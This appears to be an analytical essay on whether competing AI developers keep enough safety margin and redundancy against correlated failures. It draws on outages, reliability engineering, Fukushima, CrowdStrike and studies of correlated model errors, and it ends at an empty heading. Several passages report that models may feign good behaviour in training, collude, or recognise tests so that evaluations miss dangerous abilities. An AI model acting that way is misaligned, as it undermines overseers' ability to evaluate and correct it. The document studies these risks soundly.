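# Safety margins and redundancy against rare correlated failures among competing AI developers

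## The question and its terms

A safety margin is the distance an organisation keeps between what it does and the point at which it expects failure. Engineers design bridges to bear several times the heaviest load they foresee. Banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Electricity systems include power plants that run on only a few days a year. These margins cost money all the time but are rarely needed, so people in these industries have long argued about how large they should be and who should pay for them.

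The same question arises for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies compete, and most of their measures against risk remain voluntary. The question is whether the market alone leads them to maintain enough spare capacity, backup and caution against rare failures that strike several of them at once, and what changes the amount they maintain.

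### Who competes, and for what

Frontier developers are companies whose models are at or near the limit of what AI can do. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI (Grok), which many reports still call xAI. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Baidu compete with them.

AI developers release new models every few days. Amar Ujala's Hindi-language count, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), lists twelve releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, which brought the four companies' total for the year to 44. The companies compete on both quality and price. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a week in which Anthropic's newest model overtook Google's on a widely cited index of model ability, and Meta released a model for routine work priced at ten cents per million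 input tokens (the word fragments developers bill for).

Most of the money now comes from businesses, above all from software engineers who use AI agents to write code. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist, describes OpenAI winning business customers with discounts after it had lost ground to Anthropic. Goldman Sachs, which led Anthropic's stock-market listing and so has an interest in the matter, forecasts that Anthropic's yearly revenue will grow from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion in 2030. The developers also compete for talent and for more distant prizes, such as AI that matches people in all areas or improves itself. The competition sometimes slows. In August 2026, before the twelve releases of October and November, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a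 motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement held the developers back.

### Reserves, caution and redundancy

An AI developer can hold a safety margin as a reserve, which is capacity kept unused in normal times so that it is available in a failure. Spare computing power is the simplest example, but it is a reserve only if the developer can bring it into use during the failure at hand. That also takes staff who are free to find the fault and reverse it. On 14 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), a change to the way the company routed web traffic sent too many requests to a small part of its available machines. Those machines overloaded, and some users could not open ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Other machines had room, but the requests did not reach them.

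A fallback model, another kind of reserve, is an older, well-tested model that a developer keeps ready in case it must withdraw the current one. It protects against a defect in the new model but not against a failure of the machines that run both. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors on three of its models at once on 3 September 2026, so a customer who switched among those three would have gained little.

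Caution is a safety margin that a developer keeps by testing a model for longer, releasing it later, or limiting what it can do and who can use it. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, only to security customers it had approved. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That margin cost OpenAI the sales it could have made to everyone else.

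Caution is harder to measure in AI than in bridge-building, because an engineer can calculate the load at which a beam breaks, whereas an AI developer has only a rough estimate of where failure begins. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. A developer may therefore believe that its safety margin is large when it is not.

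Redundancy means having a second safeguard, system or supplier that can do the job if the first fails. Anthropic, for example, has several suppliers of computing power. It rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, and ITPro lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft among its other infrastructure suppliers. These suppliers provide redundancy only if the others have enough spare capacity to take over when one fails.

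The equivalent for AI safeguards would be a filter that screens a model's answers, added to training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. How much the filter helps depends on whether it fails on the same occasions as the training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a philosophical analysis of layered safeguards, points out that ten techniques that always fail together leave as much risk as one, and that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails at other times.

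### How failures come to coincide

Failures are independent when a failure at one developer does not change the chance of failure at the others. Independent failures can still coincide by chance. Correlated failures occur together more often than chance would produce, for two main reasons. One is a common cause, a single event or defect that makes several systems fail at once. The other is a cascade, in which one system's failure puts more load on the next than it can bear. A joint failure is one in which all or nearly all of the developers that could have replaced one another are down at the same time, however it came about.

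Suppose one developer's new model begins to corrupt the files its customers give it. The fault comes from how that developer trained the model, and its rivals trained theirs differently, so this is an independent failure. Customers can move to a rival's service until the developer repairs the model or brings back its predecessor. The rivals then serve as a backup with little burden on them, although they never planned to.

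Now suppose that the flaw lies in something all the developers use, such as a software library installed on all their machines or the work of an outside testing vendor of the kind involved in incidents in 2026. Moving to another service no longer helps, because that service has the same flaw. Many reserves don't help either. Idle machines with the flawed library installed, for example, will fail when someone switches them on. An older model from before the flaw may still work. The failures may also happen at different times, in which case the first developer affected can warn the others if it chooses to.

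In the last case, a single service fails and its customers overload its rivals. Suppose three developers each serve 100 customers and have capacity for 120 (invented figures). One fails, and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of which now faces 150. If overload brings down a whole service, both survivors fail too, although neither had a fault of its own. If only 40 of the 100 customers move, each survivor receives 20 more, which it can just serve, and the cascade stops. With n developers of equal size, if a share s of the failed service's customers look for a substitute, each survivor needs spare capacity equal to s/(n − 1) of its normal load. With three developers and customers who all move, that is half its normal load. A developer with no spare capacity can also stop the cascade if it can turn new customers away and keep serving its existing ones.

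Both halves of this mechanism have been observed, but in separate events. During a ChatGPT outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109%, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. On another occasion, Claude had errors while users were leaving ChatGPT for it, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the influx may partly explain them. ChatGPT had not failed in that case, and the users were leaving to boycott OpenAI over a defence agreement.

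The outages of 3 September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell the cases apart. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down that morning. Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, SpaceXAI an outage at its Memphis computing centre, and OpenAI a routing error.

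Taken at face value, these are separate faults that happened to overlap, but the Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. ChatGPT's trouble might then have been the end of a cascade, and some users guessed that people leaving Claude had overwhelmed it. OpenAI dated its routing error to 7.43 a.m. Pacific time, 80 minutes after Anthropic first reported errors, which fits either a cascade or coincidence. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, found no verified evidence for the users' guess, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages shared a cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses that depend on these services cannot judge how likely a repeat is until a cause is established.

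### Private and social value

The private value of a margin is its benefit to its owner, which consists of revenue that continues through a fault, customers gained, and damages the owner avoids paying. Its social value is its benefit to everyone, including the owner.

In the example of the flood, suppose that one of the two survivors had kept room for 200 customers instead of 120. It stays up and collects fees from the newcomers, which is the private value of the extra room. The newcomers also have customers of their own, perhaps a clinic's patients or a shop's buyers, who benefit and pay the developer nothing. If the newcomers go to the service with room, the other survivor avoids the overload and keeps its revenue. Both of these benefits are part of the social value, but the developer that paid for the idle machines receives neither.

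Social value can be smaller than the developer's private value. When a developer wins customers who would have found equally good service elsewhere, it gains what its rival loses, and society as a whole is no better off.

### The argument for underprovision

The case that the market supplies too little margin rests on four premises.

1. Failures at competing AI developers are linked, through common causes or cascades, so that joint failures happen more often than coincidence would produce.
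2. A safety margin pays off mainly when many developers fail together, because customers then have nowhere else to go.
3. The owner of the margin receives only part of that payoff.
4. Rivalry makes a margin costlier to hold, because the owner gives up sales, time or computing power while its rivals press ahead.

Conclusion: left to the market, AI developers hold less safety margin against joint failures than would be best for everyone taken together.

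Parts of this argument have already been published, and Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, comes closest to the whole. He treats robustness as a public good whose benefits spread across many parties, while its costs fall on the developers that slow down, narrow the use of their models or pay for standby capacity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, makes a narrower claim about safety research, which competitors can learn from without paying for it. Competitors do not benefit from a developer's spare machines in that way, so the third premise may hold to different degrees for different margins. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, states that none of the safety efforts it surveys model or reduce correlated failures across AI agents, and calls this a market failure.

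The conclusion is that a developer weighing only its own interest will hold a smaller safety margin than would be best for society, though that margin may still be large. Such a developer adds margin until the next unit would cost it more than it brings in. For society, the right stopping point is where the next unit's social value equals its social cost. Under the third premise, the social value is higher than the private value. Under the fourth, the private cost is higher than the social cost to the extent that sales lost through caution go to rivals. If caution deprives customers of a better model altogether, society bears that cost as well. Each of these two differences makes the developer stop adding margin too early.

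Each premise can be disputed. A critic of the first could argue that the developers' models, suppliers and staff differ enough that their failures would coincide only by chance. A critic of the second could argue that margins are worth their cost for handling ordinary faults at a single company, such as OpenAI's in July, and that machines bought for that purpose would also be available in a joint failure. The third is false if owners can collect most of a margin's value, for instance by charging more for guaranteed service or by keeping the customers who arrive while rivals are down.

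Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that resilience may be a competitive advantage. If damaging AI incidents become common, a firm that loses less to them can overtake one that reached the best technology first, so competition would push developers to increase their safety margins.

Denying some premises weakens the argument more than denying others. If the first premise is false, developers might still hold too little margin against their own failures, but joint failures would pose no special problem. If only the fourth is false, the third can still support the conclusion by itself, unless rivalry raises margins enough to make up the shortfall.

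## Why backups fail together

A backup is useful because it will probably still work when the main system fails. If two systems each fail once in 50 years and their failures are independent, both fail in the same year only once in 2,500 years. With three such systems, all three fail in the same year only once in 125,000 years. Real backups fail together much more often than this, and engineers have simple ways to calculate how much more often.

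### The beta-factor model

The simplest of these is the beta-factor model. It divides each system's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from a common cause that makes all the systems fail. The remainder, (1 − β)p, comes from faults that each system has on its own. With n systems, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the common cause and the second is coincidence. Adding systems shrinks only the second.

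If three competing developers each have a 2% chance of a severe failure in a given year (an invented figure) and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If instead one tenth of each developer's risk comes from a cause that hits all three, such as a flaw in a software library they all use, that cause alone creates a 0.2% chance of joint failure each year (0.1 × 0.02). Independent failures add about 6 in a million (0.018³). Joint failure is then about 250 times as likely as in the first case, although each developer's own risk is still 2%.

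| Number of developers | Chance per million that all fail in a year, independent failures | The same, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,324 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2,000 |

The second developer is a valuable backup in both columns, but the columns diverge after that. A fourth developer lowers the risk of joint failure by 98% if failures are independent, but by only about 0.3% if a tenth of them have a common cause. In the second case, adding developers cannot bring the risk below 0.2%, whereas halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, to 5% cuts it to about 0.1%. Even if only one failure in 2,500 came from the common cause, joint failure would be twice as likely as under independence.

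The true gap is probably wider than 250 to 1, because three independent failures in the same year may not overlap, while a common cause tends to stop all three developers at the same time. If each failure lasted a week, all three developers would be down at once in only about one in 900 of the years in which all three failed independently.

The model also simplifies in the other direction, by assuming that every system in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to the company's reliability software, describes this assumption. In practice, one system sometimes keeps working. Partly for this reason, risk studies of commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which have separate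 parameters for events that disable two components, three components and so on.

### Thirteen generators and one flood

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a physical example of a common-cause failure. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems depend largely on electricity. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the plant had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and all the generators started except one that was out of service for maintenance. About 50 minutes later a tsunami ran up to a height of 14 to 15 metres, while the plant's sea defences could hold back only 5.5 metres.

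The water disabled the generators in more than one way. Most of them needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the pumps that supplied it. Three were air-cooled, but two of these failed because the equipment that distributed their power was in a basement that flooded. The third, which served Unit 6 from a separate building on higher ground, was the only generator that kept running. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power. They had provisions to withstand this for eight hours, but in Units 1 to 4 it lasted more than nine days. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted.

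Ground height explains part of the difference. The Japanese government inquiry's *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* records that the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the local base level, where the water was mostly between 1.5 and 5.5 metres deep. Units 5 and 6 stood 3 metres higher, where the water was no more than about 1.5 metres deep. Unit 5 still lost its power, so higher ground alone was not enough. A backup that differs from the others is safe from a common cause only if everything it needs to work, including its cooling and wiring, also differs.

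Adding more generators in the same basements would not have helped. The station's designers also could not have calculated the risk by multiplying the chance of losing outside power by the chance of losing the generators, because the earthquake that cut outside power also caused the tsunami that disabled the generators.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

A software update can spread a common cause of failure around the world within minutes. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that has deep access to the operating system on customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed the machines that loaded it. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after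 78 minutes. By then many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the crash happened because the update made the program look for a 21st item of input when it had only 20. The company's tests had missed this, and the update went out to customers everywhere at once. A spare computer running the same program was no help if it was on at the time, but one that stayed off until CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update never received the faulty file and worked normally.

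CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which an update reaches a small group of machines first and the rest only if that group has no trouble. Staging reduces the number of machines that fail together, and so lowers β, but it does not make a faulty update less likely. It also means that the machines updated last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

### Programs written separately

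A copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, so it can't protect against them. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification of what the program must do. A computer runs them all and accepts the majority answer. With three programs, at least two must be wrong for the system to fail.

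The benefit of redundancy depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this directly. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar data against 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 randomly generated cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

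Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Collusion is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because each one Knight and Leveson identified appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and when Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers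 were very similar.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out how programs can fail on the same input even when their programmers have no contact. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to software that AI models write and check. The probability that two programs fail on the same input is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

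As an invented example, suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program ever fails on them, while on the other 1% each program fails one time in five. Each program's average failure rate is then 0.2%. Suppose also that the programmers never spoke to each other and that the programs' failures on any given input are independent. Two programs will still fail together on 1% × 0.2 × 0.2 of inputs, or 400 in a million. That is a hundred times the 4 in a million found by multiplying their average failure rates, because both programs fail only on the hard inputs.

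The covariance can also be negative. If two programs use such different methods that the cases hard for one are easy for the other, they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that this is possible in principle.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, with 23 models in total. Each model attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry cases.

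On the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they had failed independently. That ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but it understates how closely the failures were linked. The worst program failed so often that it would have coincided with others by chance on about 85 tests, which make up most of the expected 115. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, against an expected 5.

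Using different agents made only a modest difference. Ron and colleagues compared all pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs written by the same agent system, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs written by different systems. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

Most of the shared failures came from conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The specification is clear, but the geometry is easy to get wrong, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger than the second, so the programs concluded that the points did not fit when they did.

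Conditions 3 and 10 had a different problem. The specification leaves open which of two angles a program should measure. Both give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires programs to round numbers when comparing them. With rounding, the results differ in borderline cases, so some programs failed because they had read the text differently from the reference program.

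Better wording would remove the ambiguity about angles but would not make the circle problem any easier. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults they reported in 1986 came from their specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Yet one of those faults, the comparison of cosines, resembles the later trouble with angles, because in both cases a mathematically harmless shortcut gave wrong results under the same rounding rule. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis.

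### Why redundancy still helped

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let the majority decide each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

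These gains came almost entirely from outvoting mistakes that only one program made. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. Averaged over all 48 programs, that mistake accounts for about 157 of the 387 failures per program. Most of the other 230 come from the single worst program. Voting removed nearly all of those 230, because the worst program was usually grouped with two sound ones. It reduced failures from the shared mistake only from 157 to 131, because about 31% of the groups contained at least two programs with that mistake. With groups of five, programs with the mistake would still have formed a majority in about 27% of groups.

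A majority vote is also a demanding backup, because it fails as soon as two of the three programs do. Voting is necessary when nobody can tell which answer is wrong. When a failure is obvious, such as an outage, users can switch to whatever still works, and one sound system is enough. Only about 5% of the groups consisted entirely of programs with the shared mistake. An AI developer's rivals are therefore a better backup against an outage than against a subtle error in a model's answers, even if both have a common cause.

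Better programs would have helped more than voting did. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test then completed the million tests without a failure. But a buyer who had seen only the entry test results could not have known this, because the worst program had passed too. Voting was most useful as protection against unknowingly choosing a bad program.

Limits in the experiment affect how far its figures apply to AI developers. Ron and colleagues used a single small problem and ran each combination of model and language only once. The specification was published in 1986, so it may have been in the models' training data. Ghanem reports that a second repetition in 2026 also found substantial common failures among coding agents, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one run. Neither experiment can provide β for whole companies, whose systems share suppliers and staff practices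 as well as coding habits.

### Two ways to lower joint failure

Giving each system more margin, such as a higher seawall or a longer period of testing, lowers p, but it makes joint failure rarer only if the margin also works against the common cause. Suppose longer testing halves the faults specific to each of the three developers in the earlier example, from 1.8% to 0.9% a year, but does nothing about the flaw they share. Each becomes more reliable, but the chance that all three fail remains 0.2%. β rises from 10% to 18% because the common cause makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. If the testing also halves the shared risk, the chance of joint failure halves too.

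Adding safety margin of this kind takes money or time at every developer, and its designers have to know what they are guarding against. Fukushima's sea defences held back the first wave, which reached 4 to 5 metres, but did not stop the second.

The alternative is to lower β by making the systems less alike, which means paying for the same work several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent programs at about N times that of one, which long confined the method largely to safety-critical systems, and adds that language models have now made programs far cheaper to produce. However, variety produced this way may not help much. As Ghanem points out, models from different companies have typically learned from overlapping collections of public text and code, so changing vendors can leave the most important common cause in place.

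Checks that work on a different principle provide more dependable variety. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not rely on a language model's judgement, and neither does a conventional tool that scans code for known types of error. But each covers only certain kinds of fault, and a proof does not protect against a mistake in the specification. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware engineers, who look for ways their designs could fail together and then change the designs, rather than leaving variety to chance. That takes skilled people and some knowledge of how the other systems work, which competing companies may be reluctant to share. Regulation can also reduce variety if it leads every firm to adopt the same approved method.

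A system built differently from its competitors can be less reliable on its own. Suppose one of the three developers replaces the shared library with its own software. The new software is less mature, so the developer's yearly chance of a severe failure rises from 2% to 4%, but the common cause can no longer affect it. The chance that all three developers fail in the same year drops from about 2,000 in a million to 93. Customers are much less likely to lose all three providers at once, but the developer that made the change pays for the new software and fails twice as often.

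## How closely failures at different AI developers are linked

Nobody has measured β, the share of competing AI developers' severe failures that come from a common cause. Researchers have instead studied ways these failures could be linked. The developers' models may make the same mistakes, their safety techniques may have the same weaknesses, and they buy from some of the same suppliers.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

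A customer who doubts one model's answer can put the question to a rival's model, but that helps only if the rival doesn't make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models make the same mistake, using answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

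When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions offer ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would tend to pick the same ones. Comparing models within and across companies is more informative. On Helm, two models' agreement on wrong answers was only about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, while their accuracy made a larger difference. The published estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from one company agree on about 62% of the questions both get wrong, while two models from rival companies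 agree on about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond what chance predicts, as a fraction of the most there could be:

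(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar different models' mistakes on exams are, using a score that is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. They found that the score rises as models become more capable. Errors in the exams may explain part of this rise. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and count as making the same mistake.

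Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. A checker from a different company may therefore still miss the first model's errors.

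Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see what happens to people who depend on several models at once. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from a common pool, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably rejected because they were a poor match for the job, so the gap overstates the effect of common errors.

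### Forecasts and trades

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known but were left out of the prompt. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

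That conclusion is too strong, because the outcome enters every model's error. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters each pick probabilities at random between 0 and 100%. Both will forecast too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts are unrelated. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models Spiro tested.

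Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, avoided this problem by first removing the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the facts. They gave seven models 64 market situations and asked each what it would trade. They then subtracted the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the asset's true value explained, and compared what was left. If these remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho), the average over N models has variance

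(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As in the beta-factor model, adding systems shrinks only one of the two terms. The other term was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even adding an unlimited number of models would have removed only about half of the variance.

Pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated remainders, but sharing a provider made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues infer that adding providers does not address the main cause of the correlation. Their evidence is thin because the 21 pairs all came from the same seven models and at most four pairs could have joined two models from one company, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Weak models may also act more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

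The same researchers let models trade in a simulated market with one asset. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did, so acting alike was an advantage. The result reversed when every model received the same false commentary claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with no random traders, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Each market contained models from only one family, so the researchers could not tell whether a mixture would have done better.

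In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared model families using four small models that anyone can download. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten runs of one model are then equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2. A model from a different family is therefore a better backup than a second copy of the same model, but its errors are still far from independent.

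This fits the finding that it matters little which company made a model. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models, while Kim and colleagues mostly compared different models with one another. Switching to another model helps, but whether a rival made it seems to matter less.

Begin and colleagues also found that training one model on preferred answers, a standard step at most developers, raised the correlation between its runs from 0.56 to 0.80. The model became more consistent with itself, but this isn't evidence that the same step makes different developers' models more alike.

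### The objection from difficulty

Models may fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested this explanation on 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median pair of models scored 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure, well above chance. Zinner then estimated how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. After accounting for these estimates, the median remaining correlation between models' failures was −0.018, close to zero.

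The analysis comes from Future Shock, a small outfit that credits the work to Zinner and "Beacon Bot". Outsiders cannot repeat all of it from the published files, and only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to count. A follow-up with ten models and 1,500 new questions found a small link between model families even after the adjustment. Still, the objection is reasonable, and the other studies of model errors do not fully address it.

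The adjustment has a weakness, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, all of them would fail on questions about it. The adjustment would then treat those questions as hard and remove the shared flaw that matters here. It can show that particular pairs of models are no more alike than the rest, but not that the models as a group have no flaw in common. To distinguish hard questions from a shared flaw, researchers would need answers from a source other than language models, such as people.

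A customer might reply that it doesn't matter why systems fail together, because a backup that fails on hard questions can't help with them. The invented example of the separately written programs supports this. The programs were linked only because the same inputs were hard for each of them, so adjusting for difficulty would remove the correlation entirely. Yet they failed together a hundred times as often as independent programs would.

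The reply is right about single answers, but the argument for underprovision concerns failures that affect several developers at once. Hard questions reach different customers on different days, so the resulting errors are scattered and nobody loses access to every model. They would become a joint failure only if the same hard input reached all the models at the same time, as the false commentary did in the simulated market. A new kind of attack that worked on every model could have the same effect. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common, although Zinner does not claim that such conflicts are common in ordinary use.

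The reason models fail together also affects the remedy. If it is what they learned from the same data, a developer can lower β by training on different data. If the questions are simply hard, different data may help little, and customers would gain more from better models or from checks that don't rely on a language model.

### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

The techniques developers use to train their models to avoid harmful behaviour may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares the conditions under which each of seven such techniques could fail.

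Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Training on AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with another model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor guides a more capable model. Two others work differently. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering involves finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.

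The table shows whether each of six conditions could defeat these five techniques, according to the paper's analysis.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Early in training, models begin to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
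| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad example causes misbehaviour in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three easy techniques share five of the six weaknesses, so a developer that combines them gains little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, which makes them a better pair, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models.

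Human feedback is already a standard part of training. If all developers rely on it and closely related techniques, their models have the same weaknesses. If one developer discovered that its models had learned to feign good behaviour above a certain level of ability, customers who switched to a rival would get a model that had been through the same kind of training. Using different techniques across developers would lower that risk, but the least vulnerable techniques in the paper are also expensive or produce less capable models. The paper suggests keeping alternative techniques in reserve in case conditions change. Such a technique would complement a fallback model, because a developer could use it to train a replacement without repeating the flaw.

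The paper describes its analysis as highly exploratory. The analysis relies on reasoning rather than experiments, and it considers whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. Developers that share a weakness also need not fail at the same time. A batch of bad training examples affects only the developers that use it, and a sudden jump in AI ability would probably happen at one company first, which might give the others time to react.

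### One testing vendor, four developers

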